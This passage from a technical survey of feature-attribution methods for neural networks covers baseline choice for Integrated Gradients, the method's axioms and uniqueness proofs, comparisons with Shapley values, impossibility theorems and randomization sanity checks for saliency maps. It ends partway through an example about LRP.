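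Some training examples also belong to the same class as the input, and comparing the input with them reveals little about why the model chose that class. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) raises this problem for classifiers of tissue slides. For a slide with a tumour, it draws the baseline only from slides without one, so the attributions explain why the model chose "tumour" rather than "no tumour".

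### Text and tables

Words have no natural zero value, so Sundararajan and colleagues used an all-zero embedding as the baseline, although it corresponds to no word in the vocabulary. They reasoned that training tends to give unimportant words short embedding vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. For their translation network, they set every token's embedding to zero except the start and end markers of the sentence. These markers get zero attribution by construction because their values are the same in the input and the baseline.

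Another common baseline is the padding token, which fills out shorter texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length. Unlike the zero vector, it is in the vocabulary. But models normally ignore the positions it fills, so training may not have given its embedding a useful meaning. With either baseline, the points between the baseline and the input are mixtures of embeddings that match no word.

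In tabular data, a zero can be a rare value, an impossible one or a code. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (Haug, Zürn and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a category coded as 0, 1, 2 or 3, where 0 is one of the categories, not a missing value. The meaning of zero also depends on preprocessing. In a column standardized to have a mean of zero, the zero baseline is the training mean.

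### Where the choice has mattered

No baseline was clearly best in the early comparisons. Sturmfels and colleagues computed attribution maps for 1,000 correctly classified images, replaced the highest-ranked pixels with an average or blurred value, and recorded how quickly the logit fell. Training examples and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also blurred the pixels, which suggests that a test can favour baselines that resemble its replacement values. When the team instead covered a box around the centre of each map's attribution, all the baselines scored about the same and only slightly better than random noise.

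Haug and colleagues repeated the exercise on five tabular datasets, including credit card transactions, spam emails and sensor readings. They used IG, two versions of SHAP, and DeepLift, which passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network. They then replaced the top-ranked features with noise, which should lower the model's accuracy sharply if the ranking is good. On average, constant, blurred, Gaussian-noise and training-mean baselines did well. Uniform noise and the farthest point often did no better than a random control, although uniform noise had done well on images. On the credit card data, all the baselines performed equally well. Haug and colleagues suspected that baselines work better the more closely they follow the data, but the study was small and used deliberately simple models.

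Later results for plain IG show that the choice of baseline has a large effect. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested IG on 500 ImageNet photographs. Its score is higher when revealing the highlighted pixels restores the network's confidence and removing them destroys it. On a ResNet18 network, IG scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

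The baseline also changed how the methods ranked. Guided IG scored 0.254 with the black baseline, well above IG, but its 0.288 with the blurred baseline was below IG. Kim and colleagues' new path, which introduces the coarse structure of an image before its details, led IG by 0.189 with the black baseline and by only 0.010 with the blurred one. Most of the new path's apparent advantage therefore appeared only when the baseline was black.

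Myana and colleagues ran ERIG with twelve baselines on two ImageNet networks, the transformer EVA-02 and the convolutional network ResNet101. Higher scores are better for both measures in the table. "Revealing" is a network's average confidence as the pixels reappear in order of attribution, and "overlap" is how closely the attribution map matches the outline of the object.

| Baseline | EVA-02, revealing | EVA-02, overlap | ResNet101, revealing | ResNet101, overlap |
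|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (black) | 0.591 | 0.132 | 0.489 | 0.162 |
| Ones | 0.587 | 0.121 | 0.492 | 0.157 |
| One random colour | 0.589 | 0.125 | 0.482 | 0.156 |
| Channel mean | 0.591 | 0.123 | 0.490 | 0.156 |
| Channel median | 0.590 | 0.123 | 0.489 | 0.156 |
| Uniform noise | 0.618 | 0.091 | 0.455 | 0.166 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.612 | 0.032 | 0.457 | 0.158 |
| Blurred copy | 0.580 | 0.097 | 0.478 | 0.154 |
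| Pixel permutation | 0.598 | 0.052 | 0.447 | 0.164 |
| Window permutation | 0.549 | 0.027 | 0.425 | 0.137 |
| Magnitude scramble | 0.600 | 0.042 | 0.445 | 0.163 |
| Phase scramble | 0.603 | 0.058 | 0.441 | 0.161 |

The five constant baselines gave nearly the same scores on each network. Scores from the other seven varied more, and their effects depended on the network. Uniform noise raised the revealing score on EVA-02 and lowered it on ResNet101. The four baselines that scramble the image cut the overlap by 56% to 80% on EVA-02 but by at most 15% on ResNet101. A random colour made ResNet101's maps more than a hundred times as sensitive to small noise in the image, though it otherwise did no more harm than black. EVA-02's maps showed no such increase.

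The baseline colour may still matter in IG, even though ERIG scores similarly with each constant colour. IG's attributions contain the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel that matches the baseline gets no credit. ERIG's weights depend only on gradients and lack this factor, so a black pixel can get credit even with a black baseline. ERIG's maps for different colours may also differ pixel by pixel despite their similar scores.

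### Baselines made for one input

In medical images, disease can show up as something missing. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) studies pressure recordings of the oesophagus, where low values can mean that normal waves of muscle contraction are absent. A zero baseline resembles the disease, so it suppresses the attribution where the evidence is.

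They argue that a good baseline should give the model little evidence of the disease, look like a real medical image, and stay close to the input. They used generative models to create a healthy version of each patient's image as the baseline. The table below gives the share of attribution that fell outside the diseased region marked in the dataset, so lower is better.

| Baseline | Oesophagus | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
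|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Ones | 88% | 90% | 84% |
| Blurred copy | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| Training examples (expected gradients) | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 75% | 85% | 60% |
| Healthy version, variational autoencoder | 72% | 88% | 61% |

The best standard baseline varied by dataset: training examples for the oesophagus, a blurred copy for X-rays and zeros for brain scans. The healthy versions did well on all three. Real images of other healthy people worked less well, probably because they differ from the patient's image in many ways unrelated to the disease.

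Part of this success follows from the formula. Where the healthy version equals the input, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so IG cannot assign credit there whatever the model does. If a classifier relied on a hospital's label in the corner and the generator left the label unchanged, the IG map would give the label no credit. The model's gradients still contribute something, because a plain map of the differences between the two images put 87% to 97% of its total outside the marked regions. The marked regions are also an imperfect standard because, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge, the classifiers may use information outside them.

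### Baselines computed from the model

A baseline can also come from the model being explained. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) proposes a point where the model favors neither class. For example, a two-class model might have the score $f = x_1 + x_2 - 3$, where a positive score means "yes", a negative score means "no", and zero favors neither. The score at $(3, 3)$ is 3. If the baseline is $(0, 0)$, where the score is −3, each feature gets an attribution of 3, and the total of 6 explains the change from a clear "no" to a clear "yes". With a baseline of $(1.5, 1.5)$, where the score is 0, each feature gets 1.5, and the total of 3 equals the model's evidence for "yes".

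When explaining a single model, there is good reason to use a baseline for which the model's output is neutral. An all-zero input may look neutral to a person but still produce a confident prediction, and the only way to find out is to run the model on it. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark of 14 networks for molecules, did this before adopting a baseline of zeros, and every network's output was "no pattern present".

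But more than one input can give an undecided output, so this requirement does not determine the baseline. In the example, $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ also have a score of 0. Using $(3, 0)$ as the baseline gives all the credit to $x_2$, while using $(0, 3)$ gives it all to $x_1$. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* resolves this for simple layered networks by working backwards from the output and treating each unit as a small model with its own neutral input. This produces one baseline for each route from a first-layer unit to the output, and the method uses them all together. Haug and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because, at the time, it covered only certain architectures and had no public code.

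*Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) learns a baseline value for each feature by optimization. Different starting values led to nearly the same baselines, except in a few dimensions. On a digit task with known Shapley values, the learned baselines gave more accurate results than the alternatives tested.

A baseline found by optimization may still show a recognisable object, because tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can bring a network's score for a class to zero. An attribution relative to such a baseline partly describes that object. Sundararajan and colleagues had already described this risk, and they therefore ask for a baseline with no signal as well as a score near zero. A baseline computed from the model also changes when the model changes, so the attributions for two models would be relative to different baselines and not directly comparable.

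## The axioms and what they do not guarantee

Many combinations of path and baseline give attributions with the right total, so completeness alone is no reason to prefer IG. Sundararajan and colleagues justified the method with a longer list of requirements, which they called axioms. Each axiom is a property that anyone can prove or disprove from a method's formula. Sarpong and Commey value axioms because a statement like "IG satisfies completeness" is a theorem about the method rather than a finding about one dataset or network.

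### The six axioms

In the table, $a_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for the model $f$, the input $x$ and the baseline $x'$.

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $f(x) \neq f(x')$, then $a_i \neq 0$ | Only income differs from the baseline and the output changes, so income gets some credit |
| Dummy | If $f$ does not depend on feature $i$ at any input, then $a_i = 0$ | For $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, $x_2$ gets 0 |
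| Implementation invariance | If $f$ and $g$ have the same output for every input, they get the same attributions | Networks that compute $2x$ and $x + x$ get the same attribution |
| Linearity | The attributions for $\alpha f + \beta g$ are $\alpha$ times those for $f$ plus $\beta$ times those for $g$ | Averaging the outputs of two models averages their attributions |
| Completeness | $\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$ | If the output rises from 0 to 6, the attributions sum to 6 |
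| Symmetry | If swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $a_i = a_j$ | For $f = x_1 x_2$ at $(1, 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$, each feature gets ½ |

IG satisfies all six axioms, but the original condition for completeness, that $f$ is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, is too weak. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives the Cantor function as a counterexample. This function rises continuously from 0 to 1, but its derivative is 0 almost everywhere, so IG would give its only feature 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

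Their own proof uses two stronger conditions. The function must be Lipschitz continuous, which limits how steeply it can change, and its gradient must exist at almost every point of the path. Common networks meet the first condition but can fail the second. For $f = \max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$, the two features are equal along the whole path. The partial derivatives do not exist at these points, so IG is undefined.

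Sundararajan and colleagues also treated sensitivity as a consequence of completeness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that this is true of IG, which gives nothing to features that did not change, but not of every method. For example, a rule that gives the whole of $f(x) - f(x')$ to the top left pixel is complete, but it violates sensitivity when a change in some other pixel alone changes the output.

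Lundstrom and colleagues extended the axioms to methods that average over many baselines, such as expected gradients. Dummy, linearity and implementation invariance carry over unchanged. Completeness now requires the attributions to sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines, and symmetry applies only if the two features are interchangeable in the distribution of baselines.

### Methods that violate an axiom

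The plain gradient violates sensitivity, because under saturation it gives 0 to a feature that has changed the output.

Deconvolutional networks and guided backpropagation, two older methods that pass a signal backwards through the network, violate sensitivity for a different reason. Sundararajan and colleagues use the network

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

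With $x_1$ at 3, raising $x_2$ from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1. Both methods still give $x_2$ an attribution of 0, because they discard negative signals and the signal that reaches $x_2$'s ReLU is negative.

The same network shows how DeepLift violates implementation invariance. A second network computes

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

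The expressions inside the outer ReLUs differ only when $x_1$ is below 1, where both outputs are 0, so $f$ and $g$ are the same function. Their output is 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$ and 1 at the input $(3, 1)$.

DeepLift compares how much the input and output of each unit have changed. In the first network, the input of the last ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1. DeepLift therefore passes back half of each contribution, which gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1.5 and $x_2$ one of −0.5. In the second network, the input of the last ReLU rises from 0 to 1, as does its output, so DeepLift passes back the full contributions and the attributions are 2 and −1. LRP also gives the two networks different attributions, while IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both.

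The cause is that DeepLift goes from baseline to input in one large step. Sarpong and Commey note that the version of DeepLift used here converges to IG if that step is split into smaller and smaller ones.

Implementation invariance matters when comparing models. Two training runs can produce different weights that compute the same function, for instance because they started from different random weights. A method that violates the axiom may then give different attributions for two models that behave identically on every input.

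Guided IG, which chooses its path from the model's gradients, violates linearity. On $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$ it gave $x_1$ all 6, and on $10 x_2$ it gives $x_2$ all 30. Linearity would therefore require it to attribute 6 to $x_1$ and 30 to $x_2$ on the sum of the two models, $x_1 x_2 + 10 x_2$. But in that model $x_2$ has the larger derivative from the start, so Guided IG moves $x_1$ first, while $x_2$ is still 0, and attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$.

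### Is Integrated Gradients the only method that satisfies them?

To argue for IG, Sundararajan and colleagues first claimed that path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claimed that IG is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry.

The method that always moves $x_1$ first shows why the second step is necessary. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, it attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$, which satisfies completeness. The method also satisfies the other three axioms of the first step. Symmetry does not apply at $(2, 3)$, because the two features have different values, but at $(1, 1)$ it requires equal attributions, and the method gives 0 and 1 instead of ½ each.

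Both steps had gaps. The first relied on a theorem that Eric Friedman published in 2004 about sharing the cost of a project. In that setting, each participant has a demand, the cost never falls when a demand grows, and nobody's share is negative. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that in neural networks, raising a feature's value can lower the output, and attributions can be negative.

Their counterexample is again $x_1 x_2$, now with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0)$. The path goes from $(0, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$, then to $(1, 1)$ and then to $(1, 0)$. The output stays at 0 on the first stretch, rises to 1 on the second as $x_1$ increases, and falls back to 0 on the third as $x_2$ decreases. So $x_1$ gets an attribution of 1 and $x_2$ gets −1, although $x_2$ has the same value in the input and the baseline. This method satisfies all four axioms of the first step. But Friedman's theorem covers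 only monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and here $x_2$ rises and then falls.

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the step by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. With this axiom, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over monotone paths. They left open whether every method that satisfies only the other three axioms is an average over paths of some kind. They found the same gap in two other uniqueness claims from 2020, by Xu and colleagues and by Sundararajan and Najmi.

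Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the second step. Symmetry applies only when two features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. A method can therefore follow the straight line in those cases and curve in all others. Their example for two features adds a bend that disappears when the values match. From $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 3)$, the path is

$$\gamma(t) = (t + t^2,\; 2t + t^2)$$

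On $x_1 x_2$ this construction gives 3.17 and 2.83, whereas IG gives 3 and 3. At $(1, 1)$ the path is straight and each feature gets ½, as symmetry requires. Lerma and Lucas call the construction artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line, which is the simplest choice. But the argument for IG is then its simplicity, because the six axioms do not determine which path to use.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) first considers a stronger symmetry axiom, under which swapping the values of two interchangeable features must swap their attributions. This axiom also fails to single out IG, because a method can agree with IG everywhere except at one input and its mirror image, where it follows matching paths that are not straight. The paper then proves four results that single out IG, each under further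 assumptions. All four treat the model as a mathematical function, so implementation invariance is built in.

| IG is unique among | Axioms from the list of six | Added assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that use one monotone path | Symmetry | Affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness | Affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
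| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, dummy | Symmetric monotonicity (for ReLU networks, also non-decreasing positivity) |
| All methods with a baseline, for analytic functions only | Linearity | A rule for dividing products of powers, and continuity |

Affine scale invariance means that changing a feature's units does not change the attributions. If someone converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match, the temperature should get the same credit. This closes the loophole that Lerma and Lucas found. A change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. All features then have the same value at each of these points, so symmetry applies and the path must be straight. Because the change of units does not affect the attributions, the path must also be straight for every other baseline and input.

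Proportionality requires each attribution to be proportional to the feature's value when the model's output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this suits investors who put money into a common fund better than it suits most machine learning.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the derivative with respect to one feature is never larger than the derivative with respect to another, the first feature's attribution per unit of change is not larger either. The last result starts from products such as $x_1^2 x_2$ and requires each feature's share to be proportional to its exponent. Linearity extends this rule to sums of such products, and the continuity assumption extends it to analytic functions, because their Taylor series approximate them with such sums. This extension does not cover networks with ReLUs, which are not analytic.

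The first result makes the most natural assumption, since few users would want an attribution to depend on units. But it compares IG only with other single-path methods, so it leaves out the best-known alternative.

### Shapley values satisfy the same axioms and give different answers

Shapley values satisfy all six axioms when an absent feature takes its baseline value. Each order of revealing the features corresponds to a path that changes one feature at a time. For $x_1 x_2$ at $(2, 3)$, the two orders give attributions of $(0, 6)$ and $(6, 0)$, which average to $(3, 3)$, the same as IG. The two methods disagree on some other functions, as the following examples with a baseline of zero show.

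| Function | Input | IG | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 x_2$ | (2, 3) | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| $x_1^2 x_2$ | (2, 3) | 8 and 4 | 6 and 6 |
| $\min(x_1, x_2)$ | (1, 3) | 1 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ | (1, 3) | 16 and 48 | 19 and 45 |

Sundararajan and colleagues give the minimum of two features as an example. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, $x_1$ is the smaller value, so only changes in $x_1$ affect the output and IG gives it all the credit. Shapley values split the credit because the output stays at 0 until both features have moved. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

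For products of powers, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prefer IG to Shapley values. In $x_1^{100} x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, $x_1$ is a factor a hundred times and $x_2$ once. IG gives them 100/101 and 1/101 of the total, while Shapley values give them half each, a split that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive. In the last row of the table, the IG attributions are in the ratio 1 to 3, like the feature values, but the Shapley values are not. Shapley values therefore violate proportionality, one of the added assumptions that single out IG.

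*Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that a different set of axioms can lead to a different theory of attribution. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because the answer depends on which axioms one prefers. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that there is a single best method. In cost sharing, no method can have every desirable property, and the same may be true of attribution.

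Shapley values usually take far more computation than IG. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so even one order of the features takes about 10,000 evaluations of the network. Shapley values also require outputs for images that mix pixels from the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that these images can be unlike anything in the training data and distort the attributions. The blends along IG's straight line can be unnatural too.

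### Equal attributions, opposite behaviour

None of the six axioms guarantees that an attribution shows how a model's output would change if a feature changed slightly from its present value, yet people often read attributions that way. A rejected loan applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help, a question known as recourse, and an auditor wants to know whether an X-ray model responds to a watermark. In a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials, researchers read Shapley values near zero as a sign that a rule had no effect on the outcome.

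In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that such readings can be no better than guessing. A model with one feature shows why. Let the input be $x = 1$ and the baseline 0, and suppose the user cares about values between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Model | Output up to 0.5 | Output from 0.5 to 1.5 | Attribution | Slope at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
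| A | $x$ | $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| B | $3x$ | $2 - x$ | 1 | −1 |
| C | $1 + x$ | $2 - x$ | 0 | −1 |
| D | $2 - x$ | $2 - x$ | −1 | −1 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, whatever the method. Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so the feature gets an attribution of 1 in both. But raising $x$ from 1 to 1.4 raises the output of A to 1.4 and lowers that of B to 0.6. An applicant who took the positive attribution as advice to raise $x$ would get a better result from A but a worse one from B.

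Models B, C and D are identical between 0.5 and 1.5, yet their attributions are 1, 0 and −1. The attribution of 0 for C does not mean that the feature has no effect on C's output. Comparing two models' attributions therefore does not show whether the models respond alike near an input.

The attributions correctly account for the change from the baseline. In model B, the output rises by 1.5 on the first half of the path and falls by 0.5 on the second, and IG gives the net gain of 1. The error is inferring the slope at the end of the path from that total.

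### The theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's task as a hypothesis test. The user must decide between two ways the output might respond when feature $j$ moves by up to $\delta$ from its present value, for example rising or falling. The user sees only the attribution and may use any decision rule, including a random one. Because a good rule must work for every model that behaves in either way, a rule's success rate for each behaviour is its lowest probability of a correct answer across all models with that behaviour.

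The theorem applies to complete and linear methods, including IG and SHAP. "Linear" has a narrower meaning here than in the list of axioms. It means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The linearity and dummy axioms together imply this.

There are two assumptions:

- The baseline lies outside the neighbourhood that the user cares about. If there are many baselines, some of them must fall outside it.
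- The class of possible models is rich enough. It must include models that have either behaviour inside the neighbourhood and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Networks of ReLUs of reasonable size can do this.

The proof generalizes the table above. It fixes the model's behaviour near the input but leaves the slope outside that neighbourhood free. Changing this slope changes the output at the baseline, so by completeness it can produce any attribution. For models B, C and D, a slope of $s$ for inputs below 0.5 gives an attribution of $(s - 1)/2$, so a slope of 21 would give 10. For a model with many features, the proof adds up one-feature functions and uses linearity to treat each separately.

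So for any two behaviours there are two models with the same attribution. Suppose that the user's rule answers "falling" with probability $h$ when it sees this attribution. It is right with probability $h$ on the falling model and $1 - h$ on the rising one. Neither worst-case rate can be higher than these figures, so

$$\text{success rate for "rising"} + \text{success rate for "falling"} \le 1$$

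A coin flip already reaches 1, with one half for each.

If the gradient exists and the neighbourhood is small enough, the plain gradient reliably distinguishes a model that responds to a small change from one that does not. Complete and linear methods can fail on this task however small the neighbourhood is, because the distant baseline still affects them. In the example, the gradients of A and B are 1 and −1. The gradient does better than IG on this task even though IG satisfies the sensitivity axiom and the gradient violates it, because the axiom concerns the difference from the baseline, while the local task depends on the slope at the input.

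The gradient is not a general replacement, though, because it can mislead about larger changes, as it does under saturation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) gives the gradient of a piecewise constant function as an example of an uninformative explanation. A model whose output changes only in jumps has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, whatever it has learned.

### From the worst case to typical models

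A worst-case theorem does not show how often the problem occurs. Bilodeau and colleagues first calculated the frequency for a simple family of models, $f(x) = a x^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. For $n = 2$, an input of 1, and baselines with mean 0 and mean square ½, the attribution is $a/2 - 1$ and the slope at the input is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2, which happens in about 29% of draws.

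They then ran experiments on eight standard datasets, training ten networks with different random seeds on each.

| Dataset | Type | Average test result |
|---|---|---|
| Wine origin | Table | 100% accuracy |
| Credit approval | Table | 80% accuracy |
| Chess outcome | Table | 99% accuracy |
| *E. coli* proteins | Table | 85% accuracy |
| Abalone age | Table | Mean squared error of 4.5 |
| MNIST (digits) | Images | 99% accuracy |
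| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Images | 90% accuracy |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Images | 80% accuracy |

For each network, they computed attributions on 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they made 20 copies of each example and varied one feature across the copies in even steps, up to 10% of its range in either direction. In the recourse task, the question was whether the average output was higher above the feature's current value than below it. In the spurious-feature task, the question was whether the output varied more than it did in 80% of comparable cases. They tested every non-categorical feature in tabular data and a sample of ten pixels in images.

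Each attribution method then predicted these answers at 40 thresholds. SHAP and IG were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model to outputs near the input) sometimes did much better. No method clearly beat guessing on images. Ranges from 1% to 50% gave results similar to those for 10%.

The test changed only one pixel at a time, and the gradient could not predict the effect either, so the image results do not show a failure specific to complete and linear methods.

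The recourse results on tables also depend on an assumption in the test, that a larger attribution means raising the feature would raise the output, whether the feature is above or below its baseline. For the linear model $f(x) = 2x$ with a baseline of 0, IG gives −2 at $x = -1$, although raising $x$ raises the output. Dividing this attribution by the feature's difference from its baseline, $x_i - x'_i$, would recover the slope of 2. The tables were standardized, so a baseline of zero was the mean of each feature, and many values lay below it. SHAP, which compares the input with training data, has the same problem.

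Bilodeau and colleagues also ran IG with each feature's minimum as the baseline. It generally did better than with zeros but was often still close to guessing. No value lies below the minimum, which may explain part of the improvement. The theorem does not depend on this choice of test, because it fixes the input and allows any rule for reading the attribution.

### Ways around the theorem

Linear models avoid this problem because their slope is the same everywhere. If $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, IG gives $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, and dividing by the difference between input and baseline, when it is nonzero, gives $w_i$. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks they trained on tabular data were fairly simple, which would explain why the gradient worked better there than on images.

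Limiting how steep a model can be does not ensure that its attributions indicate whether the output is rising or falling at the input. The functions $|x - 0.5|$ and $-|x - 0.5|$ never have a slope steeper than 1. Each has the same output at 0 and at 1, so with a baseline of 0, both get an attribution of 0 at $x = 1$, even though the first is rising there and the second is falling. A useful guarantee would require ruling out such bends between the baseline and the input, or at least showing that training rarely produces them.

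Moving the baseline into the neighbourhood removes the theorem's first assumption. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the attribution is 0.1 for model A and −0.1 for model B, which correctly shows that A's output rises and B's falls. But these attributions explain only the small change in output between inputs 0.9 and 1. They no longer explain the difference between the outputs at 0 and 1, which is the kind of difference people use a black image or an average customer as a baseline to explain.

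*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

To answer a precise question about a small change, the user can also query the model directly instead of using attribution. In the one-feature example, the outputs at 0.9 and 1.1 show that A rises and B falls. To check whether a model uses a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues propose repeatedly changing the watermark's pixels at random within a chosen range and recording whether the output ever moves by more than a set amount. The check raises no false alarms. For ten pixels, changes of up to 5% and an output shift of more than 1%, they estimate that roughly 20,000 evaluations would detect a dependence about 90% of the time if the model's slope is at most 1. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this approach is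 better for testing a suspected cue of a few features than for searching a whole image.

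## Randomization tests: does the map depend on the trained model?

Besides checking an attribution method's formula against axioms, researchers can change the model and see whether the attributions change too. A network with random weights has learned nothing from data, so if a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map cannot explain what the trained network learned.

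Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They warned against judging maps by eye, using the example of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes of brightness in an image. It uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled the maps from some attribution methods.

### The two tests

The first test randomizes the network's weights. In cascading randomization, the tester computes a map for one image with the trained network, replaces the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random values, and computes the map again for the same class. The tester then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no trained weights remain. In a second version, the tester randomizes one layer at a time and keeps the others trained, to find out which layers the map depends on.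 For Inception v3, an image network trained on ImageNet, the cascade took 17 steps.

In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a new network of the same architecture on the shuffled set. Large networks can memorize such labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained their networks to more than 95% accuracy on the shuffled training set, although the networks did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared these networks' maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

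They mainly measured similarity with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They calculated it for both signed attributions and absolute values. For photographs they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness, and a correlation between the edge directions in the two maps. To check that high scores indicate real similarity, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four average scores were within 0.002 of zero.

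### Which methods passed

| Method | After randomizing weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, IG | Object still visible, signs change | Digit still visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit still has positive attributions |

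Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass the randomization tests but guided backpropagation fails. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also fails. In one example, they applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The maps from the trained network and from a completely random one were practically indistinguishable.

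Whether a method passes depends partly on how similarity is measured. Grad-CAM is counted as passing, but by SSIM its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as the guided backpropagation maps did. By signed rank correlation, IG and gradient times input scored the same as the plain gradient on that network, and their correlations fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

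A programming error also exaggerated the failure of guided backpropagation. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed that a bug in the original code kept the method's maps identical even after the randomization had reached the early layers. But in their corrected tests, the map still did not change when they randomized the last layer, which determines the predicted class.

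### Why guided backpropagation changes so little

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative signals at every ReLU during the backward pass. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that, in a convolutional network with random weights, the resulting map approximately reproduces the input image.

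Consider one small patch of the image, $y$, and the first-layer filters that look at it. A filter with weights $w$ responds only if $w \cdot y > 0$, so every filter that responds points at least slightly in the direction of the patch. In other directions the filters are random and cancel out when added. If the weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $c$, and filters that do not respond count as zero, the average filter is

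$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

which is a rescaled copy of the patch. The plain gradient adds up these filters with positive and negative coefficients, so the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive coefficients, so the copies add up.

This result requires small patches, because when a patch has few pixels, the random parts cancel with few filters. A random network with 64 convolutional filters reproduced a picture of a cat better than a fully connected random network with 70,000 hidden units.

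Training changes the map somewhat because the convolutional layers learn to ignore some patches, such as plain background, which then disappear from it. But when Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 and randomized only the layers above them, the map hardly changed. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

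Sixt and colleagues found a related problem in several versions of LRP. One common rule, the $z^+$ rule, passes back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices tends to turn every starting signal into the same pattern. For example, suppose that every layer has two units and multiplies the signal by

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

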